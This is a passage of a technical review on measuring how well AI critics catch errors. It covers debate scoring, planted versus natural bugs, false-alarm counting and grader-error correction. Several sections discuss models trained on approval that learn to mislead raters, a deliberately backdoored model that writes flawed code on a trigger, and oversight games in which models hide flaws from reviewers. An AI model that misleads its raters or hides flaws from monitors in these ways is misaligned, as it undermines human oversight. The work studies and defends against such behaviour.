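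The same calculation can show what a critic adds. Suppose the critic lowers the judge's belief in truthful arguments from 0.8 to 0.75 and its belief in false ones from 0.6 to 0.3. The agent score difference rises from 0.29 to 0.92, even though a few false alarms make truthful arguments slightly less convincing. If the critic instead halved the original figures to 0.4 and 0.3, the difference would stay at 0.29, because the judge would doubt both kinds of argument more but be no better at telling them apart.

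Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on Brier scores in their experiments, because the logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is zero. Their formula simplifies to 2(*p*<sub>⊤</sub> − *p*<sub>⊥</sub>), so scores range from −2 to 2. They tested it on 100 mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| What the judge hears | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| No argument | 1.24 |
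| One model's argument | 1.23 |
| One model's argument, with a chance to question it | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate between two models | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Hearing an opponent helped a little, but questioning a single model did considerable harm. These results come from one weak judge and easy problems. An average can also hide individual questions on which lying is rewarded, and a model may learn to lie on them during training. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the worst cases, which matters most where a single undetected failure would be serious.

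### Where the misleading outputs come from

People can write misleading outputs, models can produce them on instruction, and training that rewards approval can produce them as a by-product. The source affects how certain the tester is of the truth and how closely the outputs resemble what a critic will face.

| Source | How the truth stays known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People asked to mislead | The author records the flaw | Slow, and limited to what people think of |
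| Models told to defend a wrong answer | The tester picks the answer from a key | The model may be poor at misleading |
| Models trained on approval | A key or test suite settles each answer | Expensive, and tied to the checker used in training |

Human authors provide the best record of what is wrong with an output, and they can work on tasks that have no answer key. A model that follows instructions is much cheaper and can write many wrong answers to the same question. The tester knows these answers are wrong without having to understand the argument.

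But a model that has been told to mislead can be bad at it. When Kenton and colleagues instructed their solver to give wrong answers, it made careless omissions and leaps that its own reasoning did not support, and sometimes it revealed the instruction. When it was trained further to win the judge's approval, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly. A critic could do very well on the outputs from before that training and still be useless against a model that had learned to win approval.

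Wen and colleagues found a similar gap with detectors that read a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs when given a certain trigger, and such a detector picked out the flawed programs with an AUROC of 0.993. On programs from models trained for approval, a similar detector did little better than chance. Critics read the answer rather than the activations, so they may not fail in the same way, but the result is still a good reason not to test them only on deliberately induced deception.

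Outputs from models trained on approval are the most realistic, but they mislead a particular checker. If the models were trained to convince unaided raters, their outputs show whether a critic can catch what those raters miss. They do not show what would happen if the generator were then trained against raters who use the critic, and finding that out requires a new round of training.

### Ordinary and misleading errors side by side

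A report on a critic should give its recall on ordinary errors next to its recall on misleading ones, ideally measured on answers to the same questions. It should also give the critic's false alarm rates on sound answers, both those written in an ordinary style and those written persuasively. Without those rates, readers couldn't tell whether a critic scored well on misleading outputs just by objecting to persuasive writing.

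| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on ordinary errors | 80% | 70% |
| Recall on misleading errors | 45% | 65% |
| False alarms on sound answers, plain style | 10% | 10% |
| False alarms on sound answers, persuasive style | 10% | 40% |

Critic B has much higher recall than critic A on misleading errors, but much of the difference comes from flagging answers for their persuasive style. If half the persuasive answers are wrong, only 62% of critic B's flags on them are right, compared with 82% of critic A's.

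Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to this design in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They kept the answer the same and varied the explanation that came with it. The models gave only a verdict, so the share of wrong answers they rejected corresponds to a critic's recall, and the share of right answers they rejected corresponds to its false alarm rate.

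| What comes with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| An ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| The reasoning that produced the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A test on answers without explanations would have overstated recall by about 13 points. Ordinary explanations lowered recall about as much as persuasive ones, so a test on wrong answers with ordinary explanations would have predicted recall on the persuasive ones almost exactly. Across 41 persuasion techniques, how rhetorical an explanation sounded did not correlate with how much it reduced the rejection of wrong answers, so testers can't assume that more forceful writing makes a test harder.

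Overall accuracy hid most of the change, falling by less than two points, because the models also rejected fewer right answers. Cai and colleagues separated the two effects with signal detection theory. Discriminability, *d*′, measures how well a judge tells wrong answers from right ones, and the criterion, *c*, measures how readily it rejects answers of either kind:

$$d'=z(\text{recall})-z(\text{false alarm rate})\qquad c=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(\text{recall})+z(\text{false alarm rate})\bigr]$$

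The function *z* converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Using the average rates in the table, adding an ordinary justification moves *c* from −0.46 to −0.84 but barely changes *d*′, which goes from 0.54 to 0.61. The models became more lenient but no worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In principle, a tester could correct for this by having the models reject answers at a lower level of suspicion, although warnings and instructions to solve the problem first gave only limited or inconsistent protection.

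Wen and colleagues' results look more serious. The share of all judgements that were wrong rose by 7 to 16 points, which suggests that their raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as well as more lenient. If the raters had only become more lenient, fewer wrongful rejections should have offset part of the rise in wrongful approvals. The comparison is loose, because Wen and colleagues tested people and the other study tested models. Another important difference is that the persuasive explanations came from a model following instructions, with no feedback on what worked, while RLHF had repeatedly rewarded Wen and colleagues' model for whatever won approval.

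People may also respond to rhetoric differently from models. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge 68 model-written debates about detective mysteries with known culprits. The judges were sensitive to rhetorical strategies that exploit human biases. Testing a critic's verdicts on persuasive answers therefore does not show whether raters who read the same answers will believe the critic.

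On this evidence, a critic's score on ordinary answers is a reasonable estimate of its score on answers that a model was merely told to defend, as long as the ordinary answers also came with explanations. It is not a safe estimate for answers optimised for approval. Even the first conclusion holds only on average, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, while most of the other models rejected far fewer. The size of the drop is still unknown because none of these experiments reports how many errors the same critic's written comments catch in both ordinary answers and answers built to mislead.

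### When the generator gets stronger

A single figure for how well a critic catches misleading errors soon goes out of date, because both generators and critics improve. A better report would give recall and false alarms for outputs from several stages of a generator's training, and from generators both weaker and stronger than the critic.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studied such trends by having language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it. The study gave each model separate Elo ratings, as used in chess, for attacking and overseeing. In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers and a third judged. On three of the four question sets, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat.

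This is less reassuring than it sounds because one debater always argues for the truth, so making debaters more persuasive strengthens both sides. That balance would be missing if a persuasive generator faced a weaker critic. The researchers also estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability. Debate had the best result of the four games at 51.7%, but a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

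Their coding game gives better evidence about recall. Models tried to hide a flaw in a working program, and each had to prove the flaw was real by supplying an input on which the altered program gave a wrong result. Stronger models produced more real flaws, but those flaws were no more likely to get past a reviewer. Recall therefore doesn't have to fall as generators improve. However, these were prompted models from early 2025 that had not been rewarded in training for escaping detection.

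The critic's advantage over the rater matters too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), strong models solved coding and logic problems and argued for their solutions, with weaker models as judges. In three of five pairings, adding a critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved by 7 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic's own verdicts were about as accurate as the judge's, and adding it made no difference. The judges in those two pairings also checked the solutions less often once they had a critic's opinion. This pattern needs testing on more than five pairings, but it suggests that a report should include the rater's unaided recall at every level of generator strength, since a critic whose recall holds steady may still stop being useful if raters no longer check what it tells them.

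## Do planted errors stand in for natural ones?

Planted errors make recall easy to measure, but developers want to know how well a critic catches natural ones. How closely recall on the two kinds has to match depends on the decision. A developer estimating how many errors a critic will miss needs recall to be about the same on both. A developer choosing between two critics only needs the one that does better on planted errors to do better on natural errors too. If one critic catches 85% of planted errors and 60% of natural ones, and another catches 75% and 50%, the planted scores overstate both critics' recall on natural errors by 25 points, but the better critic still scores higher.

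Planted errors have to meet a stricter standard for improving a critic than for ranking finished ones. If a developer trains a critic on planted errors, or keeps adjusting it until its score on them rises, the improvement has to carry over to natural errors. It might not, even if planted errors rank finished critics correctly, because the critic can learn to spot features that only planted errors have.

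### Inserted and detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe and harder to catch than the natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught. They measured difficulty by how often contractors' own reviews of the code were comprehensive.

The inserted bugs were probably harder to catch partly because contractors were supposed to keep only bugs that a critic sometimes missed. The comparison also leaves out natural bugs that nobody caught, so it doesn't show that inserted bugs are harder to catch than natural ones in general.

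The researchers then plotted how well each model's critiques caught inserted bugs against how often its critiques of code with detected bugs were comprehensive. The two measures mostly agreed. Every other model scored higher on both than a less-trained version of ChatGPT. Adding a search step, which samples many critiques and favours long ones that the reward model scores highly, generally improved both measures.

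Results on planted and natural bugs differed for an important pair of critics. Without the search step, CriticGPT missed far fewer planted bugs than the production version of ChatGPT, but it could be less comprehensive on detected natural bugs. A developer who chose CriticGPT for its score on planted bugs would have expected better coverage of natural bugs and might have got worse coverage.

McAleese and colleagues give two reasons: CriticGPT had become more cautious, making fewer false claims but leaving more out, and it had received less training computation than ChatGPT. It also tended to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, which probably contributed. Compared with the less-trained ChatGPT, which is a fairer baseline, the same critic had higher precision and recall on detected bugs. Training mostly on inserted bugs therefore helped with natural ones, but by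 less than the scores on inserted bugs suggest. The same caution applies to the paper's estimate that a larger ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match this critic, because it covers only inserted bugs.

Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Critique-bug inclusion measures whether a critique catches one described bug, while comprehensiveness measures whether it covers every severe problem in the code. Raters had a description of the known bug in both sets, so the researchers could have compared critique-bug inclusion across them.

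### Planted errors as training material

Critics trained only on unaltered code did worse on both planted and natural bugs, at least when scored by GPT-4 and with the compute the researchers had. McAleese and colleagues suspect the reward model caused this, because raters agree less about critiques when they have no known bug to refer to.

This supports training on planted errors, but it gives little evidence about whether they are suitable for testing. A critic can learn useful habits from planted bugs even if its performance on them is a poor measure of whether it is better than another critic. The benefit may also come from the bug descriptions rather than the planting. Training another critic on natural bugs with equally careful descriptions would test this.

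Planted errors can fail as training material even when they closely match natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used a program to insert mistakes into multiplication problems. The researchers took 100 natural mistakes by a model and sampled 10,000 artificial ones at the point where each had occurred. The samples included nearly all the natural mistakes, often with high probability. Training on the artificial mistakes still failed to teach models to correct themselves.

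### Mutants and real faults in software testing

Software engineers have studied a similar question for decades. To find out how good a set of tests is, they automatically generate many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as `<` in place of `<=`. The share of mutants that the tests catch is the mutation score, which corresponds to a critic's recall on planted errors.

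Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests for each of eight C programs. One program, from the European Space Agency, had 38 real faults. On average, the test sets caught 75% of its mutants and 77% of its real faults. Engineers had planted the faults in the other seven programs by hand, and the detection rate for these averaged 22 percentage points lower than for mutants. The people who assembled the hand-planted faults had discarded those that too many tests caught, much as McAleese and colleagues' contractors were told to avoid bugs that a critic always found. In both studies, hand-planted errors that had passed such a filter were harder to find than the real ones.

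Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants (copies of the programs with small planted errors). For each real fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without the test that exposed it. For 73% of the faults, adding that test also caught mutants that the other tests had missed, and they called these faults "coupled" to mutants. In a second experiment, they used automatically generated tests on 194 faults, and compared sets of tests that caught a fault with sets that missed it. For 182 of the faults, the sets that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores (the share of mutants caught) on code that both sets covered.

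Later work found similar coupling. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) found that 70% of 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google were coupled to mutants. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites a 2022 replication that again found high coupling rates on a larger collection of Java faults.

Just and colleagues judged that no obvious kind of small edit could have represented 17% of the faults they studied. In most of these, the algorithm itself was wrong and the developers had to rework it. AI answers can fail in a similar way, for example by solving a different problem from the one the user posed. A small change to a correct answer will not produce that kind of error.

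*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found that differences in test set size inflate the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection, because a larger set catches more mutants and more real faults just by containing more tests. Across about 300 real faults in C and Java programs, most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75, but they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 among sets of the same size. Still, among equally large sets, the top tenth by mutation score were more likely to catch the real fault, by an average of 11 points for Java and 46 for C, counting only faults where the improvement was statistically significant.

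For critics, the equivalent of test-suite size is the number of claims they make. Longer critiques catch more bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that models that invent more bugs also catch more real ones, both inserted (planted) and detected (natural). Scores on planted and natural errors could therefore rise together across critics just because some critics write more. A fair comparison has to hold the number of claims or the false alarm rate constant.

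A software test runs the program, while a critic usually only reads it. The test catches a fault if the output is wrong, no matter how the faulty line looks. A critic may notice a planted error because it looks out of place, or miss a natural one because the surrounding code was written to fit it. The software results therefore don't rule out that critics find planted errors easier to catch than natural ones.

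### Language-model reviewers on both kinds of error

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors trained on planted bugs often had over 90% accuracy on test sets of planted bugs but less than 10% precision on real code. The paper attributes this gap to a mismatch between planted and real bugs, but the rarity of real bugs could have produced it alone. If 1% of the code is faulty, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate has a precision of about 8%. Training first on planted bugs and then on real ones worked much better.

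*RTLReviewBench* offers the cleanest recent comparison. Its AI reviewers missed about three times as many natural bugs as planted ones, and 10 of the 12 models missed more of the natural bugs. Each of the 42 chip designs had a correct version, a version with a natural bug from a code-writing model, and a version with a bug planted by a small mechanical edit, so the length and difficulty of the designs cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggest that planted bugs are easier to catch because a mechanical edit changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug is in code that the model wrote to look right.

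Faulty labels could easily have exaggerated this gap. In the full benchmark of 120 designs, six of the versions labeled buggy worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulation. These six accounted for half of the missed bugs until the researchers removed them.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a much larger gap. They gave five models 100 code changes with planted bugs and 50 real changes from open-source projects.

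| Model | F1, planted bugs | F1, real bugs | Comments per real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 | 2.0 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 | 1.1 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 | 0.9 |

The models' ranking changes as well as their scores. Minimax falls from second to last, and only six of the ten pairs of models keep the same order. But the two sets differ in much more than the origin of the bugs. The median change was 5 lines in the planted set and 117 in the real set. For the real changes, a program labelled every passage the developers had altered as the location of a bug, even though many alterations were formatting or reorganisation. On another 50 real changes, for which people had written the reference comments, the two models tested, Haiku and Sonnet, scored 0.364 and 0.271.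 The program's labels therefore probably explain much of the drop in scores. The ranking on real bugs also closely follows how many comments each model wrote, the problem that Papadakis and colleagues identified.

These studies differ on whether planted errors are easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Contractors who had to get a bug past a critic produced harder ones, and mechanical edits produced easier ones. If planted errors are known to be easier, a poor score on them is still evidence that a critic is unreliable. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) uses this argument about the contradictions it planted in scientific papers. Raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, which should have made them easier to spot, yet the review systems still did poorly. A good score would have been much harder to interpret, because it could have reflected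 how easy the planted errors were.

### Looking natural is not enough

Planted errors can look real to people without being representative of natural ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 model-written faulty programs for students' work, and rated the model-written programs as more plausible on average than real students' programs (4.27 against 3.78). But the models mostly produced textbook mistakes. Faulty conditions made up 46.4% of their errors and boundary errors another 21.9%, while the students' errors were more varied. A critic that is good at catching those two kinds would score better on the artificial programs than on the real ones.

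How an error is planted also affects how closely it resembles a natural one. Ahmed and colleagues planted faults in machine learning systems, either in the data and code before training or directly in the trained model. The test inputs that exposed faults planted before training were more similar to those that exposed real faults. By analogy, a tester could cause a model to make an error while it writes an answer, perhaps by hiding part of the question, instead of editing an error into a finished answer. No study described here has tried this with critics.

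### What a mixed test set should contain

A mixed test set needs natural and planted errors in answers to the same questions. The answers should be similar in length, and both kinds of error should have the same kind of description and the same scoring. The set also needs answers without errors, so that the tester can compare critics at equal false alarm rates. The natural errors should come from test suites or expert review, because errors that raters happened to notice are too easy to find. The planted ones should come from several methods, because their difficulty depends so much on the method.

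Each error also needs a label for its kind. The tester can then split the gap between natural and planted recall into two parts:

$$\text{gap}=\sum_k (w_k^{\text{nat}}-w_k^{\text{pl}})\,r_k^{\text{pl}}+\sum_k w_k^{\text{nat}}\,(r_k^{\text{nat}}-r_k^{\text{pl}})$$

As before, *w*<sub>k</sub> is the share of errors of kind *k* and *r*<sub>k</sub> is the critic's recall on them. The labels mark natural and planted errors. The first sum is the effect of planting the wrong mix of kinds. The second is the effect of planted errors being easier or harder than natural errors of the same kind.

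In the earlier example, a critic's recall fell from 78% on planted errors to 54% on natural ones only because misreadings were more common among the natural errors. If the critic also caught 80% of the natural calculation errors instead of 90%, its recall on natural errors would fall to 50%, because calculation errors make up 40% of them. The difference in mix would account for 24 points of the 28-point gap, and the tester could remove those by reweighting the planted results. The other 4 points would come from differences between planted and natural errors of the same type, which reweighting cannot fix.

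Planted errors can still be useful for choosing a critic even if recall differs between planted and natural errors. They fail for that purpose if, for more than an isolated pair of critics, the one that is clearly better on planted errors is clearly worse on natural ones when the two are compared at equal false alarm rates and after reweighting. They fail for training if a critic keeps improving on planted errors while its recall on natural ones stays flat or falls.

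Detecting a reversal takes more natural errors than most studies have. If 20% of the errors are caught only by one critic and 10% only by the other, a tester needs about 230 natural errors for an 80% chance of showing that the first critic is better. Kumar and colleagues had 50 real changes, and *RTLReviewBench* had 42 natural bugs in its matched comparison.

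## How should false alarms be counted and weighed against missed errors?

A tester who plants errors knows what a critic should find, which is enough to measure recall. To measure precision, someone has to judge every claim the critic makes, including those that match no planted error. Suppose a tester plants four errors in a program and the critic makes ten claims. Three of the claims match planted errors, so recall is 75%. The other seven may be false, or they may describe real bugs that were already in the program. If five of the seven are true, precision is 80%, but a tester who counts all seven as false will report 30%.

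### Claims that match nothing on the list

Testers differ in how they count claims that match no known defect. Song counts them all as false, even when a claim correctly identifies a defect that existed before any were planted. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of AI code review, does not report precision, because a comment outside its list of known defects may still raise a valid concern.

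The difference between the two readings can be large. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of 20 code repositories and listed 2,457 bugs in them that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten AI models then searched the snapshots for bugs. The listed bugs were not planted, but the list, like a list of planted errors, was incomplete. In the main test, at most 8.1% of a model's findings matched a listed bug, but a panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each bug on a real input, confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings. A person also graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. Excluding findings that either the person or the panel called inconclusive, the two agreed on 93%.

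A tester can get a fair estimate by judging a random sample of the unmatched claims:

$$\text{precision}=m\,v_{\text{matched}}+(1-m)\,v_{\text{unmatched}}$$

Here *m* is the share of findings that match the list, and each *v* is the share of findings in its group that are true. The panel confirmed 96% of the matched findings, so a model with 8% of its findings on the list would have a precision of about 85%.

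Criticisms that only an AI raises can be nearly as reliable as those a human reviewer also raises. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. About 26% of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI criticisms that a human had also raised.

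Lengthening the list of known issues may still leave it incomplete. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report that people reviewed the same 50 code changes several times, each time finding real issues that the previous pass had missed. The resulting list of 136 issues still lacked 41 concerns that at least three AI tools had raised.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

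Whoever judges the extra claims will make mistakes too. In a November 2025 talk, Trębacz said that OpenAI had hired very experienced engineers to judge its code reviewer's comments, and that they still found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was right. Trębacz had the same trouble with familiar code, and once took an hour to realize that a comment that had looked wrong was correct.

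In the study of scientific reviews, two experts agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. But most of the criticisms were correct, so experts who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time.

If the grader's error rates are known, a standard correction removes their average effect. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders. For a critic's claims, sensitivity is the share of false claims that the grader marks as false, and specificity is the share of true claims that it accepts. Then

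$$\text{corrected share false}=\frac{\text{share marked false}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Take a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% that marks 30% of claims as false. The corrected share is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or about 14%. The critic's precision is therefore about 86%, although the grader's raw verdicts put it at 70%. Counting the claims shows why:

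| 1,000 claims | Number | Marked false |
|---|---|---|
| Actually false | 143 | 129 |
| Actually true | 857 | 171 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 |

More than half of the claims the grader marked "false" were true, because of the same base-rate effect that lowers a critic's precision. The raw share of claims this grader marks "false" overstates the true share when fewer than two thirds of the claims are false, and understates it when more are.

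To estimate the two error rates, a tester needs a calibration set, which is a sample of claims that people have labelled carefully and the grader has also judged. The size of this set often limits the accuracy of the estimate. With 1,000 graded claims, the raw figure of 30% has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the error rates come from 100 false and 100 true claims, the corrected figure of 14% has a margin of about 10 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most claims are true. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot, followed by more labels of whichever kind reduces the uncertainty most. Labelling 180 true claims and 20 false ones instead would cut the margin to about 9 points with the same number of labels.

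The study of scientific reviews applied the same correction to a different measurement, how often two reviewers raise the same criticism. An AI judge compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Even if no two criticisms had been alike, it would have called 3.2% of the pairs similar. The corrected overlap between human reviewers was about 3%, so the uncorrected figure would have been roughly 6%, with about half of it coming from pairs wrongly called similar.

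The correction can also mislead. When the grader is barely better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero, which magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that comparisons between models are especially fragile when the tester measures the grader's error rates on one model's output and reuses them for another's. The same could happen with two critics if one makes more obscure claims.

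| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are really false | 20% | 25% |
| Grader's specificity on this critic's claims | 80% | 90% |
| Claims marked false | 34% | 30% |
| Corrected with critic A's error rates | 20% | 14% |

The grader's sensitivity is 90% for both critics. Critic B makes more false claims than the other critic but appears to make fewer, and the correction widens its apparent lead from 4 points to 6. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data on biology questions, where the judge graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. Testers comparing critics should calibrate the grader on each critic separately.

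### Force Sampling Beam Search

Even a developer who counts false alarms perfectly has to decide how many to accept in return for catching more errors. McAleese and colleagues built a method called Force Sampling Beam Search that adjusts this balance without retraining the critic.

CriticGPT's critiques quote passages of the answer, called highlights, and comment on them. The search makes the critic keep adding highlights, and a reward model that predicts raters' preferences scores the resulting critiques.

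1. The program starts the critique with the marker that opens a highlight, so the critic has to quote something and comment on it. It samples four continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the sign that each critique has ended, along with any closing paragraph that contains no highlight. It then adds another opening marker and samples four continuations of each critique.
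4. It repeats the scoring and sampling until there have been four rounds. The first round produces four critiques and each later round eight, which makes 28.
5. From all 28, it picks the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of highlights}$$

The length term λ sets the balance. Imagine that the best critiques of three different lengths have these scores:

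| Highlights | Reward-model score | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.2 | Total, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | **3.2** |

With λ at zero, the program picks the short critique. Raising λ makes it accept a lower reward model score in exchange for more comments. Among critiques of the same length, it always picks the one with the highest score.

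McAleese and colleagues tried four values of λ, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five highlights and produced the tradeoff described earlier between missed problems and false claims. The standard version of CriticGPT uses the four-highlight setting. The same search also made ordinary ChatGPT more comprehensive, but ChatGPT did not reach high precision at any setting, so the search cannot make up for a critic that invents too many problems.

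The researchers did not know which point on this curve would help raters most, and they judged it too expensive to collect ratings and train a model at every setting. They measured the tradeoff only on code with known bugs. Every candidate critique starts with a forced highlight, so the search cannot return an empty critique. On a sound answer, it can produce only nitpicks and false alarms.

### A code reviewer that favours precision

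OpenAI built a reviewer into Codex, its coding agent, to read proposed code changes (pull requests) and comment on problems. Trębacz and colleagues explain that they accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for comments that developers could trust. Their main reason is that people bypass a safety tool that is slow or noisy, and it then catches nothing.

They want the expected benefit of a comment to exceed its expected cost:

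$$P(\text{correct})\times C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability of being correct at which a comment is worth posting:

$$P(\text{correct})>\frac{C_{\text{verification}}+C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}}+C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. If a real catch saves 35 minutes, a comment is worth posting when it has more than a 25% chance of being correct. If a real catch saves 125 minutes, 8% is enough. The formula treats every comment separately, so it leaves out OpenAI's biggest worry, which is that a developer who has seen too many false alarms may stop reading comments, so that even correct ones save no time.

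Changing the reviewer's instructions can adjust the balance between false alarms and missed errors. The instructions can range from reporting only critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, and a team can set its own guidelines for each part of its code.

OpenAI uses the opposite balance for the automated checks that grade code during training. Those checks should catch as many mistakes as possible and may be over-sensitive, since no developer has to read their false alarms. They can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both jobs risks failing at both. A critic for raters falls between the two, because people have to read its comments but their judgements are used in training, where an error they miss may be rewarded many times.

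To evaluate the reviewer, OpenAI had people grade its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. An ordinary GPT-5 that saw only the changed lines found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for reviewing, made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. GPT-5 caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code.

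A separate test measured recall on issues that people at OpenAI had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious ones even when it used far fewer tokens than the model that wrote the code. But when a larger token budget led it to new findings, the test could not show whether they were true, because they matched nothing on the list of confirmed issues.

### When developers act on a comment

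Another measure, available in deployment, is how often developers change the code in response to a comment. At OpenAI, they did so for 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 53% for human-written pull requests and 46% for those written entirely by Codex. Reading the 52.7% as the reviewer's precision treats every comment that led to no change as a false alarm. Zhao makes this assumption in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, stating that comments were false positives if the coding company Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, made them and developers left them unresolved.

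Whether developers change their code after a comment does not reliably show whether the comment was correct. A developer may agree with a comment and still leave the code alone because the problem is trivial or can wait. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that comments which led to no immediate change could still make developers think and inform later improvements. A developer may also follow a false comment because the change looks harmless or the tool is usually right. Some edits to the line may have nothing to do with the comment, so *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) does not treat a changed line alone as proof that someone adopted a suggestion. At OpenAI, code authors often used Codex to help respond to comments, so the same underlying model could raise a problem and then fix it.

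The share of comments that developers act on is related to precision like this:

$$\text{share acted on}=\text{precision}\times a_{\text{true}}+(1-\text{precision})\times a_{\text{false}}$$

Here *a*<sub>true</sub> and *a*<sub>false</sub> are the shares of true and false comments that lead to a change. If developers act on 60% of true comments and 10% of false ones, a share of 52.7% corresponds to a precision of 85%. If they act on 90% and 20%, the same share corresponds to a precision of 47%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with the developer as the imperfect grader. OpenAI's page does not give the two rates, so its 52.7% is compatible with both a very precise reviewer and one whose comments are false about half the time.

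Published figures for the same product also vary with who measures them.

| Source | Material | Codex comments acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | OpenAI's own engineering work | 52.7% |
| Zhao | Public repositories | 45.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Public repositories | 66.1% |

The measurements differ in dates, code and rules for deciding whether a change addressed a comment, so none is necessarily wrong. Cursor sells a competing reviewer, which scored 78.1%, the highest in Cursor's own comparison. Zhang and colleagues mostly work for Martian, which maintains their benchmark, and two work for companies whose reviewers the benchmark ranks.

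Precision looks much higher when only findings that people object to are counted as false. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. Cursor's figure counts a finding as false if nobody acted on it, but this one counts a finding as correct unless someone objected. The true precision is probably well between the two, and measuring it requires independent grading.

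How often developers act on a tool's comments gives some indication of how accurate those comments are. Zhang and colleagues had experts judge 150 comments from 11 tools without seeing how developers had responded. Developers tended to act on a larger share of comments from the tools that the experts more often found accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This supports using that share to separate clearly good tools from clearly bad ones. However, the experts saw only 6 to 32 comments per tool, too few to rank tools of similar quality or to convert the share into a precision.

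### Putting a price on each mistake

Which critic is better depends on how many true and false claims each one makes and how much weight each kind of claim gets. For example, two critics might review the same answers, which contain 100 errors.

| | Critic X | Critic Y |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 60 | 45 |
| False claims | 90 | 15 |
| Recall | 60% | 45% |
| Precision | 40% | 75% |
| Net benefit if a catch saves 30 minutes | 900 minutes | 1,200 minutes |
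| Net benefit if a catch saves 120 minutes | 6,300 minutes | 5,250 minutes |

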